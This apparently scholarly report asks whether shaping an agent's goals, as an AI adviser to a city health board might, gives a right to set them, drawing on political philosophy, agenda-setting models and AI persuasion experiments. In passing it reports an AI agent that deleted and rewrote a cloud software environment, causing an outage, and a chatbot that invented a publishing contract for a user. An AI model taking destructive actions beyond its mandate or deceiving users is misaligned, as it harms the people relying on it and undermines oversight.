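# Whether influence over an agent's goals confers authority to set them

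## The question and the terms it needs

This report examines the disputed claim that influence over an agent's goals, if it is strong enough or of the right kind, gives whoever has it the right to set them. An agent is any person, group or machine that acts in pursuit of goals. To influence an agent's goals is to affect what it aims at, as parents, teachers, advisers and newspapers do, and as an AI system can when it ranks options, scores them or argues for one of them. Authority over goals is the right to decide what they will be, and philosophers have argued for centuries about who has it and why, mostly with governments in mind.

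Suppose a city health board has money for one new programme, which could be cancer screening, longer clinic hours or vaccination. Before the meeting, an AI system ranks the city's health problems, scores the three programmes against that ranking and writes a case for vaccination. Most members had been worried about late cancer diagnoses, but they find the case convincing and vote for vaccination.

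The board set the goal in the sense that its vote made vaccination the city's aim. But a member who had to explain her vote would point to the ranking, and with a different ranking the money might well have gone to screening. The system also influenced the tradeoff weights, which are how much one aim counts against another when the board cannot fully meet both. Screening mostly helps older residents, and longer hours help people who cannot leave work during the day. Scoring those programmes against childhood vaccination on a single scale requires deciding how much each group's gain is worth.

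People could know everything about how the members came to change their minds and still disagree about who was entitled to set the goal.

### Levels of goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. The goals must be plausibly attainable, their achievement must be reliable, and the outcome must not be a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or a lottery win, which no honest method can reliably deliver. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. That someone can be a person, a company, a government, a body as loose as a research community, or an AI whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. No evidence of consciousness is required, so the framework leaves room for an AI system to set goals as a matter of fact.

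Goals come in levels, and Chin and colleagues use four, adapted in part from older work on management.

| Level | What marks it | The health board's version |
|---|---|---|
| Ideals | The mission, distant vision or final purpose behind the other goals | Nobody in the city dies early of something preventable |
| Strategic | Abstract, long-term and hard to prove wrong at the outset | Cut deaths from infectious disease over ten years |
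| Tactical | More definite, in support of a strategic goal | Fund the vaccination programme this year |
| Operational | Procedural and usually easy to check | Open clinics in four schools by October |

The agenda gave the board a tactical choice between three programmes. But the AI system also ranked the city's problems, placing infectious disease above late cancer diagnosis. In doing so it proposed a higher-level, strategic goal, which the members may have accepted without noticing that they were voting on it. Chin and colleagues think this sort of help is wrong for the upper levels, because strategic goals are hard to prove wrong even some time after a group has acted on them, and organisations set them too rarely to give an AI much to learn from. They suggest that AI systems may need to stay "advisory" there, supplying analysis without proposing goals, and that management boards should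 go on choosing by their usual methods.

Whether a goal is strategic, tactical or operational also depends on whose goal it is. Hiring one more driver is an operational matter for a delivery company, but taking the job may be a strategic one for the driver. Similarly, a tactical vote by the health board could settle the next ten years for a nurse whose post depended on longer clinic hours. Anyone who says that an adviser "only affected the details" should therefore say for whom they were details.

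Chin and colleagues hold that control requires both setting goals and revising them, because plausible goals often fail and circumstances change. In their example, a tourist driving to the airport meets heavy traffic. She can change her route or book a later flight, and if there is a storm at the destination she can call off the trip. Each change gives up a lower goal to protect a higher one, and a tourist who refuses to leave her original route may lose the whole holiday. Likewise, if few parents bring their children for vaccination in the first winter, the board can add evening sessions, move the money to screening or reconsider the ranking itself.

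An adviser's effect on which goals a board chooses can differ greatly from its effect on whether the board later revises them. The AI system might have swung the vote in May but have no part in whether the board reconsiders in January. Or the board might have bought an expensive system built around vaccination targets and be unable to afford to change course. It would then keep meeting the targets while losing sight of their purpose.

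The authors express the relation between goals and means as a function, f(g, s), which takes the value "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a means that can reliably bring it about. An agent is in control of a goal g if it has some means s available for which f(g, s) = yes. This condition doesn't depend on who chose g. A board could have complete control over the goal of vaccinating the city, with every dose delivered on time, without having had any say in choosing that goal. Chin and colleagues insist that full control includes choosing the goal.

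Even in the full sense, though, control is an ability. The paper states explicitly that control implies nothing about whether the goals are good. Nor does it imply that whoever has control has a right to it. A usurper can set goals and achieve them without any right to do so, and a lawful government in exile may be unable to do either.

### Influence, power and authority

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) complained that confusion about how power differs from force, influence and authority hindered a general theory of how communities make decisions.

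Influence, the broadest of these terms, means causing a change in what someone believes, wants or does, by any means, including sound argument and bribery. Power is the capacity to cause such changes, whether or not it is used. A finance director who could freeze the health board's budget has power over the board even in years when she leaves the budget alone.

A person has de facto authority when others generally obey, and do so because enough of them believe that the person has the right to decide. People also obey a robber, but without believing that he has that right. Legitimate authority is the right itself, which makes a decision binding on others because of who made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most contemporary political philosophers separate the two and treat the right as the more basic idea. That seems correct, because one cannot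 describe what the obedient people believe without mentioning the right, and their belief can be mistaken.

Writers outside political philosophy, often following the sociologist Max Weber, tend to call an authority "legitimate" when people accept it. If a survey found that the board's staff considered the AI system's rankings legitimate, that would be evidence of de facto authority, but it would not settle whether that authority was legitimate in the philosophers' sense.

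The weakest form of a right to decide is a liberty, which means that the authority does no wrong in issuing and enforcing directives, whether or not anyone has a duty to comply. A stronger form is what philosophers call a normative power, the ability to change people's duties by following some procedure, as a person who makes a promise creates a duty for herself. A right to rule is stronger still, because it combines the liberty and the power with a claim that others not interfere. For the health board, the normative power matters most. Its vote gives the city's finance office a duty to release money for vaccination, which the office did not have before. The AI system's report may have reached the same office a week earlier, but it did not change anyone's duty to pay.

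Such a power has a scope. The board can choose among health programmes but cannot close a school. The power also belongs only to those with standing, meaning those entitled to take part in deciding the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a company chairman who proposes a time for the next board meeting and asks for objections. Silence counts as consent. In a variation by Lea Brilmayer, a legal scholar, a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal. Silence is not consent in this case, however sensible the proposal, because he has no place in the procedure. An AI system's principal is whoever has the standing to set and revise the goals it works towards. In the running example, that is the health board, acting for the residents.

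Experts have a different kind of authority, which philosophers call theoretical. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, whereas a practical authority's directive is a reason to act. The AI system might well be a theoretical authority on how many hospital admissions each programme would prevent. A few philosophers hold that governments, too, are at most theoretical authorities, experts on what people's duties already are, so the boundary between the two kinds is not fully settled.

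People often treat these notions as the same, and even careful writers occasionally do. Chin and colleagues discuss a December 2025 incident, involving an outage of more than thirteen hours, in which an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a software environment at Amazon's cloud business. They say the agent inadvertently received "authority" to re-set goals. "Technical access" would be a better term, because an agent with the right passwords has the power to make such a change, but if it got them inadvertently, nobody had decided that it was entitled to make it.

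### Counsel and command

Hobbes separates advice from authority in chapter 25 of *Leviathan*, where he distinguishes counsel from command. He thought people confused the two because both are often phrased as "do this". A person commands when he says to do something "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", and counsels when his reasons come from the benefit to the hearer. One of Hobbes's biblical examples of counsel is "Sell all thou hast; give it to the poor", because the reason offered is the hearer's own treasure in heaven. When Jesus tells his disciples to fetch an ass and her colt, he is commanding them, because the reason is their master's will.

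The same division applies to obligation. A man can be obliged to do as he is commanded, for instance because he has covenanted to obey. He cannot be obliged to do as he is advised, since the harm from ignoring advice is his own. If he covenants to follow the advice, Hobbes adds, it becomes a command. So only an undertaking by the health board could make the AI system's advice binding. The board might resolve, for example, that the top-scoring programme automatically receives the money. That would be a delegation, an act by which someone with authority gives another a limited power to decide. Without such an undertaking, the advice would not bind the board however good or insistent it was. Hobbes classes even exhortation, with its metaphors and appeals to passion, as "counsel vehemently pressed". He also denies that anyone can claim a right to be another's counsellor.

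Parts of Hobbes's account fit the example badly. He thought that commands serve the commander's own benefit, which is hard to reconcile with a speed limit. A health board also acts for other people, and the residents suffer if it ignores good evidence about vaccination, so Hobbes's reason for saying that counsel never obliges does not apply. The board might do serious wrong by ignoring the AI system's report, but it would breach a duty it owes to the residents because of its office and the facts about disease. It would have had the same duty if a junior nurse had pointed out the same facts.

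Advice and commands still differ in the kind of reason they give, since people follow advice for its content and a command because of who gave it. Philosophers now call the directives of a legitimate authority content-independent reasons, and Robert Paul Wolff, an anarchist critic of the state, described obedience as doing what someone says "because he tells you to do it". Joseph Raz, whose theory of authority dominates the modern debate, adds that such a directive replaces some of the hearer's own reasons. An error can show which kind of reason applies. If the case for vaccination turns out to rest on a mistaken figure, the members immediately lose their reason to follow the advice, but their vote still binds the finance office until they revise it.

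The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1961), in *Between Past and Future*, drew the line more sharply, arguing that authority excludes persuasion as well as force. Persuasion presupposes equals who exchange arguments, whereas authority presupposes a hierarchy that both sides recognise as right, so wherever people resort to argument, authority is "left in abeyance". On that view, a system that argues its case to the board is not exercising authority over it. Arendt had in mind a particular historical form of authority, which she believed the modern world had lost, and her contrast is too strong as a general rule. A court publishes its reasons, and its judgment binds the losing side even if that side finds them weak. Giving arguments is therefore compatible with having authority, although the court's authority doesn't come from its arguments.

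### The disputed inference

The reasoning that would take the AI system from influence to authority is short:

1. The AI system shaped the health board's goals.
2. Whoever shapes an agent's goals may set them.
3. So the AI system may set the health board's goals.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. We assume in the example that the system shaped the goals, but only experiments can show how often this is true of real systems. The premise that whoever shapes goals may set them is what justifies moving from a fact about causes to a right.

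The claim that the system "may" set the goal is worth arguing about if "may" means that the system has the normative power to do so. Its choice of vaccination would then bind the board and the finance office because the system had made it. If "may" meant only that the system does no wrong in proposing a goal, few people would object, and little would follow, since anyone may send a proposal to a health board.

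Understood this way, the premise also covers too many people. The local newspaper shaped the board's goals with its articles on cancer waiting times. So did a vaccine manufacturer's sales representative and the chair's sister, who works in a clinic and complains about its hours. They cannot all have the right to set the board's goals, because they would set different ones. A defender of the inference needs to explain why the AI system's influence gives it a right the newspaper lacks.

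One possible ground for the system's authority is origin. If the system formed the goals, and the board would never have had them otherwise, then perhaps they are the system's to direct. A second ground is knowledge. The system draws on more studies than any member has read and predicts deaths more accurately, and on this view those who know best should decide. A defender might instead point to agreement, since the members heard the argument and voted yes without being forced. The ground might also be effective control. If the board adopts the system's proposal every year, the system already settles the matter in practice, and the board's right to overrule it starts to look like a formality. Economists call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

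## How an AI system can shape goals without deciding anything

The AI system had no vote when the health board chose vaccination. Its influence came from the preparatory work. Before any vote, someone has to list the problems, draw up the options, choose how to compare them and specify what a vague aim means in practice. Each of these jobs can change which goal a board adopts, but a board that gives them to an AI system keeps all its formal rights.

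In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defines automatic authorities as automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by substantially determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Such power can work in several ways. In Lazar's example, Alice can affect Bob's interests directly, by breaking his arm. She can change his options, by threatening to have it broken unless he hands over his employer's secrets. Or she can change his beliefs and desires, for instance by showing him evidence that leaking the secrets would benefit society, and she may do this using only true statements. An AI system that advises a health board works mainly by changing options, beliefs and desires.

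Lazar's title uses "authorities" in a sense close to de facto authority, not to refer to a right. He says people have "automatically accepted" these systems' power, and he treats whether the right people hold that power as a separate test.

### Choosing which problems reach the agenda

Suppose the city's health department keeps a list of forty problems and the board has time to discuss five. The AI system ranks the forty, and the clerk puts the top five on the agenda. The members debate and vote freely on those five, but they never discuss the sixth, even though none of them voted to exclude it. If the system ranks problems by hospital admissions, damp housing and loneliness will probably rank low, because few doctors write either on an admission form. A problem that the department never recorded cannot be ranked at all.

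Bachrach and Baratz called this "nondecision-making", which they defined as "the practice of limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues". People do it by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Bachrach and Baratz were criticizing researchers who looked for power only in a community's visible decisions. Such a researcher at the health board's meeting would record a lively debate and a free vote, but would have nothing to record about damp housing.

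But the concept has a weakness that matters more for AI systems than it did for city politics. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that it fails to separate issues that somebody covertly keeps off the agenda from issues that stay off because of a general bias in how a community works. If the company that supplied the ranking had taken money to push cancer down the list, the city could sue the company and buy another system. But if the bias comes from the admission forms, nobody planned it, and a new system that uses the same forms will produce much the same list. Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, similarly distinguishes people who dominate others knowingly from people who do so without realising it, and thinks this allows us to distinguish the cases morally. That seems right about blame, but the board's agenda is the same in both cases.

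Bachrach and Baratz say a person responds to "authority" when he complies with a command because he finds it reasonable by his own values. By that definition, the AI system's influence gave it authority over the board as soon as the members found its case convincing. But they also apply the word to people brainwashed into loving Orwell's Big Brother, a case they call "gruesome", so they can't mean that whoever has authority is entitled to it.

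### Choosing which options the board compares

Once a problem is on the agenda, somebody has to choose which responses the board will compare. The health board saw three programmes. The AI system may have started with thirty and dropped the rest as too expensive, too slow or too unlike anything in its data. Perhaps one of the dropped programmes was a van offering cancer checks in the evenings, which might have pleased both the members worried about late diagnoses and those worried about working people. A member who prefers the van to all three programmes will end up with something she likes less, even if she votes honestly.

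Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems exert much of their influence at this stage, by forming what the paper calls the option-space through a series of translations. A system might measure how much help people need by their predicted cost, reduce their merit to a score, express the risk they pose as a probability, and offer an opportunity only to those above a set threshold. The institution can then recognise and act on some possible futures, while others are hard even to describe in its terms. For example, a family has no way to register a need that doesn't show up as a predicted cost.

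Ji makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. In one familiar example, a student picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while the same technology is automating the simple programming work that graduates used to start with. She has plenty of degrees to choose from, but AI has made one future look attractive and reachable while also changing what that future will contain. Ji argues that having many options doesn't guarantee a meaningful choice, because the person may have had no chance to question how those options came about. Ji calls this "authority", though "influence" would be more accurate.

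*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) calculates how much someone can gain by controlling the options alone, when the person who chooses knows exactly what he wants and can't be fooled. In the model, an "agenda setter" proposes a level of public spending, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The fallback is generally set by law. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind people like school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that their service is important.

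With one voter the arithmetic is short. Say his ideal budget is 5 million, and he dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is q, he will accept a proposal x whenever x is at least as close to 5 as q is:

|x − 5| ≤ |q − 5|

If refusal leaves a budget of 2 million, which is 3 million below the voter's ideal of 5 million, he will accept anything from 2 to 8 million. The setter proposes 8 million and gets it, assuming that an indifferent voter says yes. If refusal leaves 4 million, the voter will accept only budgets from 4 to 6 million, so the setter can get at most 6 million. For any fallback of q million below 5 million, the setter gets 10 − q million, so the setter gains more when the fallback is worse for the voter. If the fallback is 5 million or more, the setter can't improve on it.

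In both cases the voter keeps the right to decide. Nobody has deceived him, and when he approves 8 million he still thinks 5 million would be better. He would vote for 5 million if a rival could put it on the ballot, but only the setter can make proposals. The public body therefore adopts a goal far from the voter's own, although neither his wants nor his rights have changed.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off when the setter may raise some money without asking them, a result they admit looks perverse. In the example, a law that let the setter spend 4 million without a vote would leave the voter with a budget of 6 million, which is 1 million over his ideal. A law that required his approval for everything above 2 million would give him more to decide but leave him with 8 million, which is further from his ideal.

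There is some evidence of this outside the model. Before 1987, Oregon school districts whose voters rejected a spending proposal often fell back to a budget of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net made districts much less able to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Two of the three had built the original model, but the change in the law still tested it, because the result could have gone against them.

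The original model covers a single vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) extends it to a series of votes, with the setter tailoring each proposal to what earlier votes have left in place. Although the voters are sophisticated and the setter can't commit to future proposals, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial fallback. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds when the range of possible policies is rich enough, such as when a legislature is dividing money among groups.

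An AI system that advises a health board usually has much less control than the setter in this model. *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The setter knows what every voter wants and is the only one who can make proposals, whereas any board member can propose an amendment or ask for more options. The model becomes relevant when members have that right but can't use it. If the report arrives the evening before the meeting, and unspent money goes back to the state at the end of the month, then refusing the system's proposal means having no programme at all, and members will accept much that they dislike.

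How often a board says yes is also a poor measure of this sort of influence. A setter who wants the biggest budget and proposes 8 million always succeeds, but so does an adviser who only wants to please the voter and proposes 5 million. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who has a perfect record because he sends Congress only bills it is likely to pass, and they deny that this gives him power over Congress.

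### Fixing the measures and the weights

The health board's three programmes do different kinds of good, so the AI system scored each of them out of ten for lives saved and for shorter waiting times. To combine the scores it needs a tradeoff weight. Call the weight on lives w, a number between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for waiting times:

total = w × (score for lives) + (1 − w) × (score for waiting times)

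| Programme | Lives saved | Waiting times | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.6 | Total at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 6.2 | **7.6** |
| Clinic hours | 4 | 9 | **7.0** | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Vaccination | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | **6.6** | 6.8 |

Longer clinic hours score highest at w = 0.4, vaccination at 0.6 and screening at 0.8. In terms of w, the totals are 2 + 7w for screening, 9 − 5w for clinic hours and 6 + w for vaccination. Clinic hours and vaccination tie when 9 − 5w = 6 + w, at w = 0.5. Vaccination and screening tie when 6 + w = 2 + 7w, at w = 2/3. So clinic hours score highest when w is below 0.5, vaccination when it is between 0.5 and 2/3, and screening when it is above 2/3.

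The scores are the same throughout. Even if the members agreed on every fact about the three programmes, whoever chose w would still have settled which programme came first. More research on vaccines or cancer can't determine w either. Vaccination wins only if one point on the lives scale is worth more than one point but less than two points on the waiting scale. That depends on how much the city should care about preventing a death compared with a nurse or a bus driver getting an appointment without losing a day's pay, which is the kind of question a health board exists to answer.

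Even when both measures get equal weight, the ranking depends on how each is scaled, so equal weighting isn't neutral. At w = 0.5, clinic hours and vaccination tie on 6.5 and screening trails on 5.5. If the system had scored waiting times out of five, giving clinic hours 4.5, vaccination 3 and screening 1, and had left lives out of ten, screening and vaccination would tie on 5 and clinic hours would come last on 4.25. Halving a scale has the same effect on the order as halving its weight. Somebody has to choose the scales, and also what to measure. A third column for cost, or for benefit to the poorest districts, could change the order again.

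The list of options also affects the result. With vaccination off the list and w still at 0.6, screening beats clinic hours 6.2 to 6.0, so whoever removed vaccination would have directed the money to screening without changing a score or a weight.

If the system prints the weight w on the first page, a member can ask why it is 0.6 and have the totals recalculated at 0.4. A system that instead writes a persuasive memo calling vaccination "the balanced choice" has also weighed lives against waiting times, but the memo contains no number to question. Even a member who had all six scores could infer from vaccination's first place only that w was between 0.5 and 0.67.

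Lazar describes a real dispute of this kind from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health officials hoped that smartphone apps would help them trace the contacts of infected people. The apps seemed likely to work best if they fed into manual contact tracing, but that could create a central database of who had been near whom. To work properly on iPhones and Android phones, they needed a Bluetooth protocol developed by Apple and Google. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not feed into manual tracing. In effect, they decided how much weight to give privacy for every country that wanted to use the protocol. Lazar leaves open whether they chose well. He objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, even if those authorities would have chosen the same design.

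### Filling in goals that people left vague

Most goals are incomplete when an AI system receives them. The health board's ideal was that nobody in the city should die early of something preventable, and a system that ranks programmes by that ideal needs to know what "early" means. Suppose, with invented figures, that screening would prevent 20 deaths a year among people of about 65, and vaccination would prevent 4 deaths a year among children of about 2. If every death before 75 counts the same, screening is five times as good. If the system counts the years each person would otherwise have lived, up to age 80, screening saves 20 × 15 = 300 years and vaccination saves 4 × 78 = 312. Both are ordinary readings of "early", but the board never chose between them and may not have known there was a choice.

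*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), by Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft, argues that such gaps are normal because people hold some goals without having put them into words, and discover others only by acting or reflecting on what they have done. The paper cites earlier research in which people who listed their objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important, even when the decision was a strategic one for their organisation. It also cites evidence that AI systems shape the requirements of a piece of work in ways that users do not always notice. It proposes that AI systems at work should keep an explicit, lasting record of what people are trying to achieve.

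An AI system can therefore be useful by guessing. If board members keep asking about children, it might suggest that the board cares most about years of life. But the guess could easily be wrong, because the evidence comes from past messages, documents and meetings, while a goal is about what someone wants to happen next. The members may have asked about children only because a school had just had a measles outbreak.

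Molinaro and colleagues therefore separate inferred goals, which are the system's estimates of what a person is trying to achieve, from endorsed goals, which the person has set or accepted as her own. The record in their design displays the two differently, keeps a history of changes and notes whether each item came from the person or the system. Inferred goals are candidates for people to revise and should not automatically gain the same status as endorsed ones. In the health board's case, "maximise years of life saved" would stay on the record as a proposal until the board adopted it.

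The distinction is good but hard to maintain in practice. Molinaro and colleagues concede that asking people to endorse every change could become a burden, so a system has to select which changes are worth asking about, which is another way of shaping the goals. A busy member may also accept a list of twelve inferred goals as readily as she accepts cookies on a website. Her click gives the system better grounds for acting on the list than silence would, but it's weak evidence that she has thought about any of the goals.

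Filling in a vague goal can go further than the other mechanisms, because it can change what people want. The voter in Romer and Rosenthal's model still wants a budget of 5 million when he approves 8 million. But a member who came to the meeting with only a general wish to prevent early deaths may leave caring about years of life, and may continue to care about them. Ji tells of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time and showed them to a chatbot. Over several months it praised them, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and finally named a place where he could meet an agent. No agent came, because the chatbot had made everything up. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Most goal-shaping doesn't involve deception, as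 this case does, but the case also shows a loose hope gradually turning into a definite plan.

The social theorist Steven Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz had missed this kind of power. In a passage quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013), he asks whether the supreme exercise of power is not "to get others to have the desires you want them to have". When somebody keeps an issue off the agenda, people still have a grievance, at least in private, but they may have none if somebody has shaped their desires.

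That makes Lukes's kind of power difficult to detect. A member who now sincerely wants vaccination looks the same whether the AI system changed her mind or she would have come to that view anyway. Lukes needed an account of people's real interests to tell the cases apart, and his critics have disputed whether anyone can supply one. Researchers can test a single piece of advice more simply by showing it to some people but not others and comparing what they want afterwards. This can show that the advice changed people's goals, but not whether the change was bad for them. Teachers and parents change people's desires all the time without anyone considering it domination.

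### One adviser for very many boards

Civil servants and doctors may find all this unremarkable, because a human adviser would also have had to cut forty problems down to five, leave out most of the possible programmes and decide what "early" meant. Lazar accepts this. Companies that tried to guide people to reliable information during the pandemic had to choose what to show, leave out and put first, and he thinks there was no "neutral" way to do it because people disagree deeply about which information matters. Ji agrees that families, teachers, markets and stories have always shaped what people aspire to, and that every recommendation contains some view of what counts as success.

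So selecting and framing are not wrong in themselves, and an AI system that does both openly and carefully helps the health board. But the objection doesn't show that selecting and framing confer authority, because the clerk who types the agenda does both too and gains no authority over the board's goals.

When one system advises many people, its choices are no longer independent of one another. Suppose 180 cities have the same three programmes and the same scores, but each has its own human adviser. The advisers differ in how much weight (w) they give to lives compared with waiting times, and their weights are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9. Then 60 cities choose clinic hours, 50 choose vaccination and 70 choose screening. If all 180 instead use the same AI system, with w set to 0.6, they all choose vaccination. If an update later moves w to 0.7, they all switch to screening without any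 city having debated the change.

No adviser in the first case, however persuasive, could have had an effect that large. The cities also lose a way to find out that they were wrong. When 70 of them fund screening and 50 fund vaccination, a board can compare its results with its neighbours' after five years. If they all fund the same thing, the board can't make that comparison, and a member who asks the next city for a second opinion will hear the one the board already has.

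Influence can also be too weak to matter to any one person and still decide a collective outcome. Lazar gives the example of someone who can shift each voter's choice by a fraction of a per cent in an evenly divided electorate. If a million voters were evenly split, moving half a per cent of them from one side to the other would make the result 505,000 to 495,000. No voter would notice anything odd about her own decision, and anyone who studied voters individually would correctly conclude that the effect on each was tiny.

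Using the same weight everywhere has some merit. It is hard to justify counting a bus driver's time for more on one side of a city boundary than on the other, and treating like cases alike is one of Lazar's standards for the proper use of power. A national health ministry might reasonably set one weight for all 180 cities, but it would have to announce and defend the weight, and voters could remove the government that chose it. Lazar contrasts this sort of arrangement with COMPAS, a commercial program that courts in several American jurisdictions have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The head of the company that makes it can choose one understanding of fairness over another, and that choice affects thousands of cases. In the past, Lazar says, nobody could have influenced bail decisions in so many places without going through legislatures and courts.

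In that case the influence clearly belongs to the company. With newer systems it is harder to say who holds the influence. If an engineer set the weight at w = 0.6, the 180 boards are subject to the engineer's employer, and the AI system is only a tool. If the weight emerged from training, and nobody at the company knows what it is or could reliably change it, Lazar thinks the system itself may be exercising power. He requires only that the system can affect people substantially, could act differently, and is not under another agent's effective control. It need not be conscious or morally responsible. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users.

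Even then, on Lazar's view, the system would not have gained a right to set the weight. He argues that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to govern it comes from those people. A system that advises one health board may need only the board's general willingness to listen. But because 180 boards follow this one, it needs a much better account of who entitled it, or its makers, to choose w.

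## How far AI systems change what people want

The AI system in the running example changed the health board's vote. Several large experiments have tested whether real systems can do this. Researchers usually ask people their opinion of a policy, let them talk to an AI system and then ask again. The results are strong evidence that AI systems can change opinions, but much weaker evidence that they change what people ultimately want.

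### Experiments against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with people who argue competitively or professionally. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations.

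In the first three experiments, each participant rated her agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100. She then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade her to support the proposal, and rated it again. Software chose her partner at random, and nobody told her which she had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement beyond that group's change.

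The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved people by about 13 points on average, more than any group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
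| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this made no statistically clear difference to how persuasive they were.

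The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying.

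In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after their conversation. They talked with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6p per person and the AI raised them by 21.3p. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

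This research followed two large studies from 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, also led by Hackenburg and published in *Science*, measured attitudes to policies and found that AI systems persuaded best when told to supply information. Hackenburg and colleagues later used that instruction in their own policy experiments. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, found that conversations with AI could shift voters' preferences.

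In the 2026 experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade people and paid those people to listen. A health board that asks an AI for a ranking doesn't tell it to persuade anyone, and the board's members can stop reading. The 13 points are therefore better evidence of what an AI system can do when told to persuade than of what happens when someone asks it for advice.

### Beliefs about means and changes of aim

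A policy is usually a means to something else, so a person can change her mind about it without changing what she ultimately wants. Suppose a board member weights lives saved at 0.7 and shorter waiting times at 0.3. With the scores used earlier, screening (9 for lives, 2 for waiting) gets 6.9 and vaccination (7 and 6) gets 6.7, so she intends to vote for screening.

The AI system could win her vote for vaccination by persuading her that screening saves fewer lives than she thought. If she lowers screening's score for lives from 9 to 8, its total falls to 6.2. The system could instead leave her beliefs about the programmes alone and persuade her to care more about waiting times. With a weight of 0.6 on lives, screening gets 6.2 and vaccination 6.6. She votes for vaccination either way, and a survey asking whether she supported it would record the same change of opinion.

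The two members could later vote differently. If the system's cancer figures turn out to be wrong, a correction will lead the member who changed her beliefs to support screening again. It will not change the vote of the member who changed her weights, because with a weight of 0.6 she prefers vaccination even on the original figures. Her new weight will also affect her votes on housing, ambulances and every other issue that involves a trade-off between lives and time.

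A researcher could test for this directly by describing two invented programmes and stipulating their effects. One might score 8 for lives and 2 for waiting, and the other 6 for both. Someone who gives lives a weight of 0.7 and waiting 0.3 would prefer the first programme by 6.2 to 6.0, while someone with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would prefer the second by 6.0 to 5.6. Asking people to choose between such pairs before and after a conversation would show whether their tradeoff weights had changed, whatever they now believed about vaccines.

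None of the main outcomes in the 2026 experiments separates beliefs from weights in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on factual claims suggest that much of the persuasion came from changing beliefs. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points each. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. But information can also change what people care about. A member who reads thirty facts about patients losing a day's pay may give waiting times more weight afterwards. The researchers say their data do not show why making more claims is more persuasive.

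The donation result also doesn't show that anyone acquired a new aim. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. A participant who already wished children well could give more simply because she now believed her 50p would do some good. Participants also rated the AI well above the canvassers at helping them make definite plans to act, which is help with carrying out an aim.

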